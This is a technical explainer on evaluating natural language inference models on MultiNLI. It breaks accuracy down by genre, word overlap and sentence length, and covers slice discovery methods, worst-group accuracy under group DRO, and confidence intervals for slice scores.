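# Breaking down natural language inference accuracy by genre, lexical overlap and sentence length

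## The inference task, MultiNLI and its single accuracy score

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies that another, the hypothesis, is true or false. A model assigns each pair one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral covers every other case. An older name for the task is recognising textual entailment.

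NLI became a popular test of language understanding because the answer can depend on nearly anything in a sentence (the meaning of a word, a quantifier such as "most", the tense of a verb, whom a pronoun refers to), yet the output is still simple enough to mark automatically. MultiNLI, or MNLI, a corpus of about 433,000 labelled pairs, is one of the most widely used English benchmarks for the task. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the corpus and includes a handful of pairs that illustrate the labels.

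In an entailment pair from the 9/11 Commission's report, the premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and the hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." All four people who checked the pair agreed on the label. In a contradiction pair from a transcribed conversation, the premise is "Met my first girlfriend that way", and the hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." One of the four checkers chose neutral instead. In a neutral pair from the magazine *Slate*, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." A lacto-vegetarian eats dairy products but may not enjoy cheese, though one checker chose entailment.

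Contradiction needs the most careful definition of the three labels, because two sentences can conflict only if they are about the same thing. Williams and colleagues repeat an older example in which one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same boat, and neutral otherwise. The MultiNLI instructions deal with this by asking for sentences about the particular situation or event in the premise.

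### How annotators built the corpus

MultiNLI was modelled on the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) of 2015, which has about 570,000 pairs and uses photograph captions as premises. According to the summary in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels, and four further annotators then labelled some 57,000 of the pairs. Captions are short and describe what a camera can see, so they leave little room for words like "yesterday", "believe" or "should". By 2017 the best models were also within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, so the corpus could no longer separate strong systems well.

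MultiNLI used the same method with different text. Nine of its ten sources belong to the Open American National Corpus, a freely available collection of American English, and the tenth is a set of free works of fiction. Williams and colleagues removed duplicate sentences within each genre, sentences shorter than eight characters, and material such as formulae and bibliographic references.

| Genre | Source of the premises | Training pairs |
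|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free works of 1912–2010, by Isaac Asimov, Agatha Christie and others | 77,348 |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases from government websites | 77,350 |
| Slate | Popular culture articles, 1996–2000 | 77,306 |
| Telephone | Transcribed telephone conversations, 1990–1991 | 83,348 |
| Travel | Berlitz travel guides, early 2000s | 77,350 |
| 9/11 | The 9/11 Commission's public report, 2004 | 0 |
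| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations in person, early 2000s | 0 |
| Letters | Fundraising letters, late 1990s to early 2000s | 0 |
| OUP | Five Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 0 |
| Verbatim | Short pieces on linguistics for general readers, 1990–1996 | 0 |

Each genre has 2,000 test pairs and 2,000 development pairs, which researchers use for tuning and analysis. The five genres with training data form the matched sets and the other five form the mismatched sets, so each test or development set holds 10,000 pairs. The mismatched sets measure how well a model handles kinds of text that were not in its training data. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test portions. The test labels are not public, so researchers submit predictions to a website and get back a score. To find out which pairs a model got wrong, they use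 the development sets, whose labels are public.

Crowdworkers saw one premise at a time and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The 387 workers used five versions of the instructions, adapted to the type of text, with a separate version for the 9/11 report because of its subject. Since each premise yields one hypothesis per label, the labels are nearly balanced, and a program that always gives the most common label scores only 36.5% on the matched test set.

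Four other workers then labelled each development and test pair. Their labels and the writer's intended label make five votes, and a label with at least three votes becomes the gold label, against which models are scored. To keep the workers attentive, Williams and colleagues labelled 1% of these pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus for each match. All five votes agreed on 58.2% of pairs. The gold label differed from the writer's label on 5.6% of pairs, and no label reached three votes on 1.8%.

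Pairs without a majority label stay in the files, but standard evaluations exclude them. Madaan and colleagues dropped them and kept 9,815 of the 10,000 development pairs. A genre of nominally 2,000 pairs therefore has about 1,960, and anyone recomputing a published figure has to drop the same pairs.

### The kinds of model

The models discussed later differ mainly in when they combine information from the two sentences. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, without access to the other sentence. The simplest version is the continuous bag of words (CBOW), which adds up the vectors of the individual words and so gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same representation. Recurrent encoders take word order into account, and the usual one is the bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), which processes the words in sequence from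 both ends. Williams and colleagues averaged its internal states to get the sentence vector. In both cases, a small classifier then takes the two vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product, and predicts a label.

In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) admitted only models of this type. Each model had to represent each sentence as a fixed-length vector and could not use attention between premise and hypothesis. Attention lets a network weight some words more heavily than others as it processes a given word. Nangia and colleagues wanted to compare ways of representing a sentence, and they thought that much of the difference between attention models lay in how those models align the two sentences.

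Joint encoders do allow that contact. The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), a recurrent network from 2017, aligns words of the premise with words of the hypothesis before it predicts a label. BERT, which Google released in 2018, takes both sentences as one sequence, and every word can attend to every other from the first layer on. Researchers first train BERT to fill in masked words in large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled MultiNLI pairs. RoBERTa has much the same design but a larger first stage of training, and DeBERTa changes the form of attention. T5, from 2019, also takes in the two sentences together but outputs its label as text. Researchers still use and develop such encoders. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained two new ones on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the open Ettin family, which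 *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced, includes models with up to a billion parameters.

GPT-type large language models (LLMs) are usually not trained specifically on the MultiNLI task. The researcher writes a prompt containing both sentences and a question, and takes the model's answer word as its label. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026), a study of how models cope with deleted and shuffled words, used this question: "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" For models they ran themselves, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the most probable of the three possible answers. A prompt can also include a few solved pairs as examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) varied the number from none to fifteen for five small open models.

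### Where the score stands

Researchers usually report MultiNLI results as a single aggregate accuracy, the share of all test pairs for which the model's label matches the gold label.

| System | How it works | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (2017) | Sentence encoder | 64.8% | Williams and colleagues |
| BiLSTM (2017) | Sentence encoder | 66.9% | Williams and colleagues |
| ESIM (2017) | Joint encoder | 72.3% | Williams and colleagues |
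| Best shared-task entry (2017) | Sentence encoders, combined | 74.9% | Nangia and colleagues |
| BERT-large | Joint encoder, fine-tuned | 86.3% | Park and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | Joint encoder, fine-tuned | 87.8% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| RoBERTa-large | Joint encoder, fine-tuned | 90.2% | Park and colleagues |
| UltraBERT-380M | Joint encoder, fine-tuned | 91.3% | Park and colleagues |
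| Ettin, 1 billion parameters | Joint encoder, fine-tuned | 91.8% | *Seq vs Seq* |
| T5 (2019) | Encoder-decoder, fine-tuned | 92.2% | Dikaios and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 32B | Prompted LLM | 89.3% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Prompted LLM | 88.9% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| GPT-4o | Prompted LLM | 81.5% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted LLM | 80.9% | Dikaios and colleagues |
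| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompted LLM | 74.2% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Grok 4.7 | Prompted LLM, reasons first | 71.8% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Prompted LLM | 67.2% | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompted LLM | 50.4% | Dikaios and colleagues |

The 2017 rows give results on the matched test set. ESIM did almost as well on the mismatched one, at 72.1%. The best shared-task entry reached 74.9% on both. It beat ESIM even though the task's rules required models to encode the two sentences separately, so reading them together was not yet a decisive advantage. The large jump in accuracy came with pre-training, in 2018 and 2019. Fine-tuned systems have gained little since, and T5's score from 2019 is still the highest in the table.

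Differences of about a point between rows mean little. Park and colleagues tried several training settings per model and reported the best result on the matched development set, which slightly inflates the scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the same set, but ran the commercially hosted models on a sample of 2,000 pairs and Grok 4.7 on only 400. Their eight LLMs also don't include the strongest models of late 2026 (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so 89% is not an upper limit for prompting. Published figures for such models are scarce. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that the GPT-3 paper was the only one announcing a new LLM that had reported an NLI benchmark.

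For prompted models, the accuracy score also depends on both skill at inference and any tendency to favour one label. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 63% of the intact pairs, about twice as often as that label can be right, and this bias accounts for much of its low score. Phi-4-Mini, one of the small models that Dikaios and colleagues tested, gave almost every pair the same label when the prompt contained only one example, but reached 80.7% with fifteen. A fine-tuned encoder does not have this problem because it was trained on almost 393,000 pairs by the same group of writers. This exposure to how MultiNLI's annotators wrote and labelled is probably a large part of why RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards, outscores GPT-4o here.

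For models near the top of the table, the gold labels limit what accuracy can measure. An individual annotator's label matches the gold label 88.7% of the time, even though that annotator's vote helped decide it. Madaan and colleagues read 40 pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model was marked wrong on and found some room for interpretation in every one. A rise from 91% to 92% may therefore reflect closer agreement with the majority of annotators on doubtful cases as much as better inference.

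None of these figures shows where a model's errors lie. RoBERTa-base's 87.8% corresponds to roughly 1,200 mistakes on the 9,815 matched development pairs. The score would be the same whether those mistakes were spread evenly, at about 240 per genre, or half of them came from the telephone transcripts. Locating the errors requires dividing the pairs into slices, which are subsets that share a stated property, such as a travel-guide source, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise, or a premise of more than thirty words. The question for the rest of the analysis is whether a model with a good aggregate score does markedly worse on some slice defined by genre, shared words or length, and if so, why.

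## Choosing slices and measuring overlap and length

To slice a test set, the analyst picks a property to sort the pairs by, a formula for computing it and one or more cut-offs. These choices should be made before looking at the model's errors. Published analyses differ on all three, so two studies of "high-overlap pairs" may cover largely different pairs.

A good property for slicing is one that anyone can compute from the sentence pair alone and that there is reason to expect will affect accuracy. Every MultiNLI pair already has a genre label, and genre may matter because a model trained on travel guides may have had no fundraising letters in its training data. Word overlap matters because a model can use it as a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label without establishing whether the inference holds. Length matters because a longer sentence gives the model more chances to make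 a mistake, and a sentence encoder has to fit it into a vector of the same size as it uses for a short one.

In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) describe a software toolkit for building and scoring slices, with NLI as one of the worked examples. They advise starting with large slices, such as long and short inputs, and moving to narrower ones later. Slices of existing data need the least computation of any test in the toolkit because the analyst can reuse the model's earlier predictions.

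### Containment and Jaccard overlap

Write P for the set of distinct words in the premise and H for the set of distinct words in the hypothesis. H ∩ P is then the set of words that occur in both sentences, H ∪ P is the set of words that occur in at least one, and the bars in |H| mean the number of words in the set. Two common formulas are:

containment = |H ∩ P| / |H|

Jaccard overlap = |H ∩ P| / |H ∪ P|

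Containment is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Jaccard overlap is the share of all words in the pair that occur in both sentences.

Containment and Jaccard overlap can differ widely for the same pair. Nangia and colleagues give an entailment example from the travel genre whose premise begins "For more than 26 centuries it has witnessed" and continues for another 21 words. The hypothesis is "It has been around for more than 26 centuries." All nine of its words are distinct, and all but "been" and "around" appear in the premise, so containment is 7/9, or 78%. The premise has 29 words, 28 of them distinct because "and" occurs twice. The two sentences together have 28 + 9 − 7 = 30 distinct words, so Jaccard overlap is 7/30, or 23%. With a 50% cut-off, the pair counts as high-overlap by containment but low-overlap by Jaccard.

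The length of the premise causes the difference. If c stands for containment, some rearranging gives

Jaccard overlap = c|H| / (|P| + (1 − c)|H|)

and |P| appears only in the denominator. Every extra premise word that is not in the hypothesis lowers Jaccard overlap and leaves containment alone. If the travel premise stopped at "countless declines", after ten words, containment would still be 7/9 but Jaccard overlap would be 7/12, or 58%.

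A strict Jaccard cut-off is therefore partly a length cut-off. If a hypothesis has ten distinct words and all of them appear in the premise, its Jaccard overlap is 10/|P|, which exceeds 70% only if the premise has 14 distinct words or fewer. Premises average 14.4 words in the fiction genre and 28.3 in Verbatim, so a slice above 70% would contain a fair amount of fiction and very little Verbatim.

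For NLI, containment is usually the better default because it measures how much of the hypothesis a model could match to words in the premise, which is the suspected shortcut. But a long premise is more likely to include common words such as "the" and "of" by chance, which raises containment slightly. Containment is also coarse for short hypotheses, since one with four distinct words can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Both formulas ignore word order, as CBOW does.

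### What counts as a word

Both formulas need a rule for splitting sentences into words, or tokens, and reasonable rules give different results for the same pair. The table shows the results for the travel pair under six such rules.

| Counting rule | Containment | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no punctuation, hyphenated words kept whole | 7/9 = 78% | 7/30 = 23% |
| The same, but hyphenated words split | 7/9 = 78% | 7/32 = 22% |
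| The same as the first row, but capitals kept | 5/9 = 56% | 5/32 = 16% |
| The same as the first row, but punctuation marks count as words | 8/10 = 80% | 8/32 = 25% |
| Stop words removed, but not "around" | 2/3 = 67% | 2/18 = 11% |
| Stop words removed, including "around" | 2/2 = 100% | 2/17 = 12% |

Skipping the conversion to lower case lowers containment by 22 points here, because "For" no longer matches "for" and "It" no longer matches "it". Analysts often remove stop words, which are very common words such as "it", "has" and "than", so that overlap reflects content. Removing them from a short hypothesis leaves so few words that a single entry in the stop list can move containment from 67% to 100%. It is also risky in NLI because many stop lists include "not" and "no", which can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

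Overlap also depends on how repeated words are counted. Nangia and colleagues give a contradiction pair from the Oxford University Press genre, about suppliers in the textile industry, whose 18-word hypothesis includes "the" three times and "in" twice. Of its 15 distinct words, 13 are in the premise (87%). Counting every occurrence gives 16 of 18 (89%). If each occurrence also needs its own match, the figure is 15 of 18 (83%), because the premise has "the" only twice. The differences are small, but they can move pairs near a cut-off into a different slice.

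"Token" can also mean the word pieces a particular model uses. These vary between models, so an analyst who measures with them will put the same pair in different slices for different models. Splitting the text into words by the same rule for every model avoids this.

### Measuring length

Length can be measured in at least three ways: the number of words in the premise, the number in the hypothesis, and the difference between the two. For the travel pair, these are 29, 9 and 20. Each measure is worth slicing separately because they vary in different ways and could affect a model differently. The longest premise in MultiNLI has 401 words, and the longest hypothesis has 70.

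A long premise may make the relevant clause harder to find among irrelevant ones, and a long hypothesis contains more claims, any of which could be false. The difference in length between the two also matters, because a model may have learned to treat similar length as a sign of entailment. Goel and colleagues use this as an example, and look for it by sorting pairs by the absolute difference in length and taking the top 10%. That slice will consist mostly of pairs with long premises, so a drop in accuracy on it could come from the length of the premise or from the difference in length. The difference also ignores scale, since sentences of 40 and 30 words differ by as much as sentences of 14 and 4.

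### Where to put the cut-offs

The two papers that introduced MultiNLI and its shared task used quite different cut-offs, and neither gives an overlap formula.

| Source | Property | Cut-off | Share of pairs selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Token overlap | Over 37% | 30% |
| Nangia and colleagues | Tokens shared by the two sentences | Over 70% | 6–7% |
| Williams and colleagues | Sentence length | Over 20 words | 5% |
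| Nangia and colleagues | Premise or hypothesis length | Over 30 or over 16 words | 20% |
| Goel and colleagues | Absolute length difference | Top 10% | 10% |

The shares for Nangia and colleagues come from 1,000 development pairs that they tagged, mostly by hand. Their overlap tag covers only about 65 of those pairs, a much more extreme group than the 30% of pairs with overlap above 37%. The travel pair meets both overlap cut-offs by containment but neither by Jaccard.

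Nangia and colleagues probably based their overlap tag on containment, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, or on something close to it. One pair they tagged has the premise "Let's look for paua shells!" and the hypothesis "Let's look for sticks." Three of the hypothesis's four words are in the premise, so containment is 75%. The pair has six distinct words in all, so its Jaccard overlap is only 50%, which is too low for the tag.

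The length tags are also hard to reproduce. Williams and colleagues report that only 5% of pairs have the "over 20 words" tag, although the average premise has 22.3 words. They may have measured the hypothesis, but the paper doesn't specify. Nangia and colleagues include a pair in their slice if either the premise or the hypothesis is long, so low accuracy on the slice could not show which kind of pair was hard. The travel premise has 29 words if "time-locked" and "color-rich" count as one word each and 31 if they count as two, so whether it is long depends only on the tokeniser.

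The main alternative to fixed numbers is to use percentiles, such as splitting pairs at the median or into five equal groups, so that no slice is tiny. But the same percentile can correspond to different values in different corpora. SNLI premises average 14.1 words, and their longest fifth starts at a much lower word count than the longest fifth in MultiNLI. Robustness Gym allows both kinds of slice at once, and one example in its documentation defines three length slices as 0 to 4 tokens, 8 to 12 tokens, and the top 20%. Reporting both the percentile and the fixed number (for example, "the longest fifth, meaning premises of more than N words") lets readers compare studies.

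Many pairs also have the same value, since length is a whole number and containment is a simple fraction. These ties leave groups uneven when they should be equal in size, so the analyst needs a rule for assigning tied pairs.

### Fixing the choices before seeing the errors

An analyst choosing among three length measures, two overlap formulas, six counting rules and a range of cut-offs could easily produce a hundred versions of "long" and "high-overlap", and some would show a large accuracy gap by chance. Goel and colleagues checked 172 slices in three hours in a case study with a Salesforce team that worked on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Accuracy fell on 12 of the slices, by up to 18%. For comparison, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about nine of 172 slices even if the model were equally good on all of them.

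The usual safeguard is to write the definitions down first and then confirm any gap on other data. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) turns this into a procedure called JANUS. The analyst lists yes/no properties in advance and sets numerical cut-offs at the median of the property, without looking at any errors. JANUS then uses one part of the data to compute the gap in error rate between examples with and without each property. It also shuffles the yes/no values among the examples many times and computes the gap for each of these "decoys", which shows how large a gap chance can produce. Only properties whose gaps are large compared with the decoys' gaps are then tested on examples not used in the selection, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

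Repantis and colleagues show why the last step matters. In one analysis, they tested 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Twenty had gaps of ten points or more, and one of these, a high density of entity phrases (names of people, places and the like), also stood out from the decoys. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with this property. On the held-out questions, the difference was 5 points. The real effect may not be zero, but 36 points would greatly overstate it.

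MultiNLI's development labels have been public since 2017, so an analyst who has read earlier studies already knows roughly which slices of the development pairs look weak. If the analyst uses those studies' results to choose a cut-off, testing it on the same pairs is not an independent check.

### Tagging inferences by hand

Length and overlap describe only the surface of a sentence pair. To study the reasoning a pair requires, analysts have traditionally read a sample of the model's mistakes and sorted them into types. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, warn that sorting a small sample by hand can give biased and incomplete conclusions. If 40% of a model's errors involve negation, for instance, the analyst can't tell whether negation is a problem without knowing how many of the correct answers involve it too. Wu and colleagues built a tool, also called Errudite, that groups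 examples across the whole validation set and lets the analyst make counterfactual edits to the inputs to test whether a suspected cause matters. When they applied it to published error analyses, they found substantial ambiguities in how those analyses had defined their groups.

A more thorough approach is to tag every pair, whether or not the model got it right. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) did this for the 3,200 development pairs of Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. Crowdworkers had written ANLI's hypotheses over three rounds, trying to fool a stronger model each time. The annotation scheme arranges 40 types of inference in up to four levels. The top level consists of numerical, basic, reference, tricky and reasoning inferences, plus a category for imperfections such as spelling errors. "Tricky" includes wordplay and changes of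 word order, and "reference" includes working out whom a pronoun stands for.

Unlike keyword tags, this scheme gives a pair a tag only if a person would need the kind of inference the tag names to reach the label. A hypothesis containing "not" counts as a negation example only if the negation decides the answer. No program could apply this test, so a linguist with ten years' training tagged the pairs by hand, which took several hundred hours.

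This approach revealed differences that slicing by length or overlap could not. ALBERT-XXLarge, a joint encoder and the best of the eight models tested, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical inferences but 0.56 on tricky ones. Pairs that depended on everyday facts, negation or tracking who is who also remained hard, even though they were common in the data.

Tagging by hand is slow, however. A second linguist re-tagged 300 pairs in about 35 hours, or seven minutes each, so the 9,815 matched MultiNLI pairs would take more than 1,100 hours. The tags also depend on judgement. The two linguists agreed 72% of the time on whether a top-level tag applied, and 91% of the time for lower-level tags. Chance agreement is 50%, the baseline Williams, Thrush and Kiela use, only for a tag that applies to half the pairs. If two people each put a tag on a random 5% of pairs, they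 would agree 90.5% of the time, nearly always because neither had used it. Many of the lower-level tags are rare, so the 91% is weaker evidence of consistent tagging than it looks.

### Letting software find the slices

Automatic slice discovery starts with the model's errors rather than with slices the analyst has chosen. The analyst supplies the data and the errors, and software searches for groups on which the model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines an error slice as a group whose average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin, and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The search has to run on validation data because a deep network fits its training examples so closely that it makes few errors on them.

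The simplest methods, such as SliceLine, search combinations of listed properties. They could return a slice such as "telephone genre, premise over 30 words, containment under 40%", which is easy to understand and retest. They cannot find slices defined by properties that are not on the list. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that relying on such labels assumes someone has already recorded the right ones.

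Other methods group examples by their embeddings, the vectors that a network computes for them, so no one has to list properties first. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) summarise several in *CB-SLICE*. GEORGE clusters examples within each class, Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss, and Domino groups examples that are similar in both content and how the model got them wrong. The resulting groups have no names, and as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out, people may struggle to see what the examples in a group have in common.

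*Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapted the Domino idea to text and tested it on MultiNLI. The method represents each pair by its embedding, the model's probabilities for the three labels, and the difference between those probabilities and the correct answer. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, whose overlapping clusters become the slices. On MultiNLI, a slice counted as an error slice if the model got fewer than 40% of its validation pairs right. The fitted mixture can assign new pairs to slices without their labels. A final step compares each slice with a list of 38 features, including sentence length and negation, to find which are unusually common in it.

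On MultiNLI, slice discovery was almost no better at predicting a model's errors than picking the pairs on which the model was least confident. With BERT, the method flagged 530 test pairs as likely errors, and 61.1% of them were, compared with 60.9% for low confidence and 35.3% for random selection. With RoBERTa, low confidence did slightly better than slice discovery (62.8% against 61.7%). The models were also weak, with about 63–65% accuracy on MultiNLI, where BERT-large normally reaches 86%. Slice discovery had a clear advantage on average across the study's nine datasets, so it may suit some tasks better than NLI. On MultiNLI, it may still help describe the errors, since low confidence alone doesn't show what the pairs have in common.

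These methods have mostly been tested on images. *Domino* (2022) recovered 36% of the known weak slices across 1,235 test settings, which covered photographs, medical images and time series but no text. Konforti and colleagues' 2026 comparison used only image datasets, and Spotlight recovered almost none of the known slices in several of them. Text has received more attention since 2025, with three different approaches.

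*BehaviorBox* looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, rather than for one model's errors. This comparison suits open-ended text, where a single right answer is often hard to define.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) use software to select examples for an annotator, who says whether each one belongs to a suspected slice. The software uses each answer to choose the next example. Using Llama 3.1 and a dataset of toxic online comments, they came close to the accuracy of full annotation with 2–10% of the slice labels. Slices with characteristic words, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. For slices defined by readers' reactions, such as comments that many people disagreed with, accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. People had defined these slices beforehand,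 so the experiment measures how few labels software needs to recognise a known slice more than whether it can find an unknown one.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to identify the first major mistake in each wrong answer and write a short label for the skill that failed. The model then merges the labels into broader categories and assigns each error to one. Unlike clusters of embeddings, these categories have readable names. However, the method examines only wrong answers, so it gives each category a count but no accuracy. To turn "misread a quantifier" into a slice, an analyst would still have to find the pairs with quantifiers that the evaluated model got right.

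Discovery software tries far more groups than a person would and reports the worst of them, so its results need checking on fresh data more than hand-chosen slices do. Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on two public benchmarks. It found groups with error rates of 85–93% on LongBench v2, where the model's overall error rate was 51%, and of 55–57% on the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%. None of the properties that JANUS tested on the same benchmarks passed its checks. This doesn't prove that SliceLine's groups were flukes, because they combined several properties and the samples had only 115 and 150 questions. In simulations with samples of that size, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point gap less than 10% of the time.

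MultiNLI is large enough for a much better check, in which an analyst runs the search on half of the matched development set, writes each discovered group down as a rule that uses only the text and its genre, and measures accuracy on the other half. Each half has about 4,900 pairs. Pairs that share a premise should stay in the same half because they are not independent. The mismatched set is a harder test, though a pattern that disappears there may still be real in the original genres.

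## How averages hide weak slices, and how to tell a gap from noise

When slices cover a whole test set without overlapping, aggregate accuracy is the size-weighted mean of the slice accuracies:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Each w is a slice's share of the test pairs, and each a is the model's accuracy on that slice. Each of the five genres in the matched set has a share of about 0.2, so a five-point drop in accuracy on one genre lowers the aggregate by about one point.

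Small slices barely affect aggregate accuracy. If a slice contains 1% of the pairs, a model that gets them all wrong scores one point lower overall than if it had gotten them all right. With 90% accuracy on the other 99%, its aggregate would be 89.1% instead of 90.1%. Few readers would notice that difference between two models.

The formula also gives the lowest slice accuracy that a given aggregate allows. If all of a model's errors fell in one slice, its accuracy there would be 1 − (1 − A)/w, or zero if that is negative. RoBERTa-base's 87.8% is compatible with 39% on one genre and 100% on the other four, although errors are very unlikely to cluster that tightly.

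Here is an invented example with two models and 10,000 test pairs.

| Invented slice | Share of pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses without negation | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Hypotheses with negation | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| All pairs | 100% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

Model A has higher aggregate accuracy than Model B, but it gets only half of the negation pairs right. If 30% of an application's hypotheses contained a negation, A would get 79.4% of pairs right and B would get 87.0%. B is the better choice whenever more than 6.25% of hypotheses contain a negation.

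Worst-slice accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the slices examined, doesn't depend on the mix of slices. It is 50% for A and 80% for B. It is also the lowest aggregate accuracy that any mix of the same slices could produce, because a weighted mean can't be lower than its smallest term. This holds only if the pairs within each slice stay similar, since a slice's average can also hide a weaker slice within it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes an image-classification test in which the worst-group accuracy of one existing method, PDE, fell by about 34.7% when the mix of photographs within the weakest group changed.

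### A measured case: negation in MultiNLI

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. It splits the pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowdworkers often used these words to write contradictions, so a model can learn to associate them with contradiction. That shortcut fails on entailment pairs with a negation word, which made up 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 0.7%.

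The standard MultiNLI files don't suit this kind of measurement, because the test labels are hidden and the development set has few pairs from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development data, shuffled them and used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Their test set has about 124,000 pairs, including roughly 900 from the smallest group.

They fine-tuned BERT in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training pairs. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims to minimise the loss of the worst group. It gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, so that those groups have more influence on the model's updates.

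| Training method | Passes through the data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 81.4% | 77.7% |

After 20 passes, the ordinary model got at least 99.9% of the training pairs right in every group, and its 17-point weakness appeared only on new pairs. Group DRO had almost no effect at that stage because every group had few training errors left to reduce. When training stopped after three passes, some training errors remained, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 12 points.

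The improvement came with a 1.4-point drop in average accuracy, which is about 1,700 extra mistakes on the test portion. If the ordinary model's worst group was the smallest one, as its reported standard error suggests, group DRO made only about 100 fewer mistakes there. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common pairs from that group are in use and how much mistakes on them matter.

Group DRO also needs a group label for every training pair, so someone has to suspect the shortcut beforehand. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still lists Group DRO's MultiNLI results of 77.7% and 81.4% among the baselines that use group labels in training.

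More recent work has tried to find the groups automatically. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked a language model to propose surface patterns as short programs, then used the patterns that affected a classifier's predictions to define groups for retraining. On the standard matched development set, worst-group accuracy was 62.1% for BERT and 71.3% for RoBERTa, and the best debiasing methods raised it to 73.9% and 77.0%. The worst group had only 87 pairs, so these gains amount to about ten more correct answers for BERT and five for RoBERTa. All these figures are for small encoders from 2018 and 2019 and may not carry over to the large models of 2026.

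### How precise one slice score is

A slice is a sample of the pairs that someone could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If the model's answers on n pairs are independent and its observed accuracy is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy. For a genre of 2,000 pairs, that margin is ±2.1 points at 67% accuracy, which is typical of the 2017 baselines, and ±1.4 points at 88%. For the difference between two genres of this size, the margin is about ±2.9 points when both accuracies are near 67% and ±2.0 points when both are near 88%.

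The simple formula works badly for small slices and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a model gets eight pairs out of eight right, the estimated standard error is zero, which implies certainty from eight examples. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

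| Correct answers | Score | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 29–96% | 31–86% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 100–100% | 68–100% |
| 26 of 28 | 92.9% | 83–102% | 77–98% |
| 54 of 87 | 62.1% | 52–72% | 52–72% |
| 1,760 of 2,000 | 88.0% | 86.6–89.4% | 86.5–89.4% |

The 87-pair row corresponds to BERT's worst-group score in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment. That score is compatible with a true accuracy of 55% or 70%.

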